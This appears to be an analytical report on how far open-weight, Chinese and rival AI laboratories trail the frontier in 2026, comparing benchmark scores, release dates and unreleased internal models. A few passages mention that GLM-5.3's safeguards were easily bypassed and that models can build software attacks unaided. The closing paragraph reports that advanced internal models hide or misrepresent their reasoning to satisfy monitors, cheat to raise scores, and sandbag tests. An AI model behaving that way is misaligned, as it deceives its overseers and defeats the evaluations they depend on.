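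GLM-5.3 came closer, scoring 160 on the cyber version of the ECI. Stewart gives 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 and 165 for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April. GLM-5.3 was therefore six to seven months behind when Epoch AI published the comparison on October 16. The top closed score had reached 171 by then, so the capability gap was 11 points, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

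Epoch AI's estimate of the lag looks longer than the lower end of AISI's range mainly because Epoch AI counted to the day of publication. GLM-5.3 was already out by August 21, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so it was released at most four and a half months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The two estimates are compatible, and there is no sign that open-weight models fell further behind in cyber capability over the summer.

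Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models can build complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open weights. Its comparison also covers whether the models can build such attacks, not how well, and Epoch AI's scores put Mythos Preview 5 points ahead.

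For defenders, though, the kind of ability may matter more. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had at most four and a half months before anyone could download a model with a similar ability. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

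A lag in months also holds only if both models get the same resources. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found open models 5.7 months behind. Time horizons for cyberattacks had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so the closed models' horizons were about twice as long. But GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. At that pace, the increase equals ten months of progress. If open models benefit as much from a larger token budget, a patient attacker could more than make up for the lag.

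Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. That helps only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds, and it did worse on the networks than a closed model seven months older.

### The forecast for December 3, 2026

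Dborin found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line fitted to the data reached zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

The forecast looked good in July, when Kimi K3 cut China's lag on the same index to about a month and a half. But on December 3, by Raschka's count using the Progress Index, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind and 31 points below the leader. The Intelligence Index doesn't support the forecast either, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on the latest version of that index in October.

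The flat average did better. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on July 27. If no other open-weight model beat it before Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced it on November 4, its lag grew to 195 days, and the average lag from July 27 to December 3 was about 130 days, or 4.3 months. The average would be lower if another model, such as GLM-5.3, took the lead in between. Four months of data from one index can't confirm an average over 18 benchmarks, but a lag of 4.3 months is much closer to five months than to zero.

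The straight-line projection failed partly because most of the fall in the overall lag had come from coding. By June the coding lag was down to a month or two, so it couldn't fall much further. Any further fall in the overall lag had to come from other fields, where the lag was mostly growing.

The forecast date also depended heavily on the method. In yaroslavvb's data for the Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in late March 2027. scaling01 fitted curves to American and Chinese scores on the same index and projected that China would overtake the United States in late 2027. On the ECI, scaling01's trend lines never crossed.

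### Where the lag has shrunk and where it has grown

Since 2024, the lag has shrunk a great deal in coding and probably somewhat in cyber capability. It has stayed about the same on general measures and has probably grown on private tests of unfamiliar problems. In the LessWrong study, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has widened since. The trend was similar on public and private benchmarks, which share no tests, so it is less likely to be an accident of the data.

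On the Progress Index, the lag of open-weight models has neither steadily grown nor steadily shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI's two averages for open-weight models on the ECI show no clear trend either.

Some of the disagreement comes from where analysts start their trend lines. DeepSeek released V3 at the end of December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later. V3 had the longest lag in yaroslavvb's series, while R1 arrived when the gap in the LessWrong study was smallest. An analyst who starts at V3 will almost certainly see open-weight models catching up, while one who starts at R1 may well see them falling behind.

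Cloutier and colleagues report the most optimistic result for open-weight models. They argue that the time these models need to catch up has halved with each era of AI. Open-weight models matched OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, 8.5 months after its release, and took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, the landmark of the agent era.

That is good evidence that open developers now copy a new kind of model faster. It is weaker evidence about their distance from the frontier, because the leaders keep releasing better models while the followers catch up with the first one. The comparison also covers only three eras, and if the landmark for the last one is GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the wait fell by less than a third.

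## Estimates for the leading laboratories and the effect of unreleased models

Estimates for open-weight and Chinese models treat the American laboratories as a single leader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are usually within a few months of one another, and first place changes often. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026, but the index ranks only models that outsiders could test, and the laboratories have stronger ones.

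### Months behind a trend line

From April 2024 to early 2026, the record score on the ECI rose by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. If progress is steady, a laboratory's score converts directly into months:

months behind = (score on the trend line − laboratory's best score) / 1.25.

The table gives each laboratory's smallest and largest distance from the line up to February 2026. A negative number means the laboratory's best model scored above the line. Mistral is a French developer.

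| Laboratory | Closest to the line, in months | Furthest behind, in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
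| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Anthropic's two figures fall in the same month because a laboratory is furthest behind just before it releases a model. The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025 moved the company from 7.1 months behind the line to 1.2 months behind.

The line is an average, and sometimes no laboratory is near it. In September 2024, just before it released o1-mini, OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the line. But the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also about five months behind, so OpenAI trailed Anthropic by very little.

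The assumption of steady progress is weakest for the newest models. Stewart reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Extending Epoch AI's line at 14 points a year gives about 168 for its release date, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the trend. If the pace has doubled, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, the same 6 points amount to only two and a half months. Some of the 6 points may also come from rescoring, since Epoch AI raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 by 2 or 3 points during the fall.

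A long lag can also shrink quickly. Meta was 19.5 months behind in February 2026. In April it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 in data from Epoch AI, a level OpenAI had first passed less than four months earlier. xAI's lag grew instead. Its Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, 12 weeks after o3's release, but Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, still scored below GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old.

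### OpenAI and Anthropic

Release dates allow a direct comparison of two laboratories without a trend line. This table uses the scores Epoch AI published in summer 2026.

| Anthropic model | First OpenAI model with a higher score | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9), September 29, 2025 | o3 (147.1), April 16, 2025 | 166 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (149.6), November 24, 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0), August 7, 2025 | 109 days |
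| Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6), February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), February 5, 2026 | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (156.3), April 16, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9), March 5, 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3), May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 (158.6), April 23, 2026 | 35 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (161.0), June 9, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3), April 23, 2026 | 47 days |

Anthropic seems to have made up most of a five-month lag over the winter. But in five of the six rows the two models differ by less than half a point, and the 90 percent range for each model is 8 to 12 points wide.

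A small revision to Epoch AI's data has already reversed OpenAI's 47-day lead in the last row. In the later data, Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, so Anthropic took the lead on the day it released the model.

### First place in the fall of 2026

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held first place for about a year, and no later model has kept it for much more than three months. Some of the 17 changes were probably laboratories replacing their own models, since Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, counts only 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4.

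The Artificial Analysis index had three leaders in two weeks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was first on October 27. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead a day later, although only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it ranked first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon then became Google's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

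| Date in 2026 | New model | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | Google's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | None (new version of the index) | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 57 | 59 or 60 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | 65 | 62 | 61 |

xAI had no model above 50 on October 27.

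The lag between close rivals is unstable because a single release adds more points than the gap between them. Suppose two equally good laboratories each release a model every 12 weeks, six weeks apart, and each new model beats the other laboratory's latest by 2 points. Each laboratory then leads for six weeks at a time, so which one an analyst names as the leader depends on the week. The follower's lag starts at zero, grows to six weeks, and changes sign when the follower releases its next model.

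The time lag can be tiny even when the capability gap is not. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, the first Anthropic model to score above 62. OpenAI's lag that day was therefore eight days, but its capability gap was still 3 points.

Google's position changed even faster in September. Its best ECI score was 157, a level OpenAI had passed in March, so Google was nearly seven months behind. Gemini 4 Argon then scored 166, according to Stewart, tying Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5.1 first only a month before Google gave selected users access to Argon on September 30.

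### How large the differences are beside the error bars

On the Artificial Analysis index, a lead of one point means little. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15 percent, so solving five more of them raises a model's total by about one point. If the tasks in all nine tests are treated as random samples, each model's total has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so the order of GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon in November could easily be due to chance. Fable 5.2's lead of 3 points is probably real, but the model costs more to run, at $26.54 per index task compared with $6.44 for Neon.

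The choice of tests adds uncertainty that a standard error does not include. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported index scores of 53 for both Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, on the new version of the index, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57.

Epoch AI's new statistical method can directly estimate the probability that one model is better than another. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 169, and Fable 5.1 scored 166. Stewart gives a 72 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, and 99 percent that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. The ranking of two models 3 points apart can therefore be quite certain even though the uncertainty range for each score is much wider than 3 points, presumably because much of the error affects both models equally.

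These probabilities depend partly on how Epoch AI handles perfect scores, which Tim H (2026) criticizes in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The ECI formula allows a perfect score only for a model of infinite capability, so Epoch AI has to lower scores of 100 percent slightly. Lowering them to 99 percent implies odds of success of 99 to 1, while 99.9 percent implies 999 to 1. This choice matters most for the leading models, which get perfect scores most often.

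### Leads that differ by task

Different laboratories also lead in different skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave 166 points overall to Astra and 164 to Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on a software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If all these scales rise by 14 points a year, OpenAI was almost two months ahead overall but two and a half months behind in software engineering.

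On October 27, six models led the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic had the top score on four tests, OpenAI on two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot AI on one each. The next day, Google's Carbon led four tests, including two that Anthropic had led and one that OpenAI had led. Google still trailed in coding and office work. On AA-Briefcase, which tests long business projects, Carbon scored 1609, below xAI's Grok 4.7 at 1638.

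In November, Fable 5.2 led the overall index, but GPT-6.2 Astra led in scientific research tasks, robotics and building interactive 3D scenes. Its 47-point lead over Fable 5.2 in 3D scenes means human judges would prefer its scene about 57 percent of the time. On a separate index of coding agents, Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58. Kan and colleagues considered GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, although it ranked first overall on their test.

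Which laboratory ranks first overall can depend on how the tester weights different abilities, and a company that mainly wants software written may be better served by another laboratory.

### Public and internal frontiers

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The sources are anonymous, and those who fear these models may dwell on the most alarming results. But mathematical results support their account. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

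Mills doesn't say how large the difference is, in points or in months. We can't estimate it from the proofs either. Once a proof is public, later models may learn it from their training data, so nobody can time how long a rival takes to find it independently.

A laboratory's *public frontier* is the best score among its released models, and its *internal frontier* is the best score among all its models, released or not. The *public-to-public lag* is the time between two laboratories releasing models at the same level, and the *internal lag* is the time between their first having models at that level. As with the lag between finished models, the internal lag equals the public-to-public lag plus the leader's release delay minus the follower's. If one laboratory's releases trail another's by one month, the internal lag is longer than a month when the leader has the longer release delay and shorter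 when the follower does.

| Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 4 months | −2 months |

In the last row, the laboratory that appears to be second is two months ahead. Between close rivals, the delays can easily matter more than the public lag, but they matter proportionally less for a distant follower. If American laboratories held models back three months longer than Chinese ones, Epoch AI's seven-month estimate of China's lag would become ten months.

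Past delays suggest that, just before a release, a laboratory's best internal model might be four to seven months ahead of its best public one. The estimated waits before the releases of GPT-4 (218 days) and Fable 5 (114 days) correspond to about 8 and 4 ECI points, at 14 points a year. The difference in points would be larger if internal progress has sped up.

### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and it was clearly in serious use during its restricted release. Stewart reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

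Which laboratory was ahead in April depends on whether Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, is counted. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, Anthropic's best public model was Opus 4.7. Among public models, OpenAI led by 5 points and Anthropic was seven weeks behind. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, the two laboratories were less than half a point apart, and Anthropic had reached that level 16 days before OpenAI.

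But OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 Pro before releasing it. If OpenAI had finished the model by early April, there would be no 16-day gap. Adding one laboratory's restricted model to a chart of public models can therefore be as misleading as leaving it out.

### If laboratories stop releasing their best models

Mills reports that people inside and outside both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, the release delay would be indefinite and the public lag would no longer be informative. Suppose a leader at 174 points stops releasing models but still gains 14 points a year internally, while a follower at 169 progresses at the same pace and releases everything. After a little over four months, the follower passes 174 and ranks first on the public chart, although it is still 5 points behind the leader's internal models.

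American laboratories may already be delaying some releases. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. If American laboratories wait longer to release models, their lead in released models will shrink even if nobody has caught up.

Followers may hold back models too. Google gave selected users access to Argon 13 days before its public release, and Epoch AI lists a Google system called AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score. A laboratory that needs customers or attention probably releases models sooner after building them than one that is already ahead, so the internal lag between a leader and a distant follower is likely longer than the public lag. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google holds models back longest.

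### What would make the internal lead measurable

Outside testers see some models before release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before it was released. Such tests usually cover a model about to go on sale, so they reveal only a few weeks of an internal lead. Although METR's assessment of Anthropic went further, access to one company can show how fast it is improving but not how far ahead of its rivals it is.

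To measure the lead, testers would need to give every laboratory's best internal model the same tests on the same dates. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 180 in January and 190 in July, while laboratory B's scores 176 and 187. The gap in July is 3 points. Laboratory A gained 10 points in six months. At that rate, it would have passed 187 a little under two months before July, which is roughly laboratory B's lag. Two rounds of testing are enough for a first estimate of both the gap and the lag.

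After each release, laboratories could also disclose when they first used the model internally and how it scored then. This would show the past delay between internal use and release without exposing current research. It would not cover models that a laboratory never releases, and laboratories would have to agree on what counts as first use, since a model keeps changing during training.

The tests would need private questions that are hard enough to separate models well above the public frontier. Testers would also have to fix how much computation a model may use, because scores depend heavily on the effort setting. A company might submit a weaker model, perhaps to hide a lead from rivals or avoid regulation, so testers would need enough access to confirm that they had the company's best.

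The hardest problem may be that models can distort their own test scores. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy human monitors, and that more capable models are better at cheating to raise their scores. A model can also lower its score by deliberately doing badly, and an evaluator who sees only the answers may not notice either kind of distortion.
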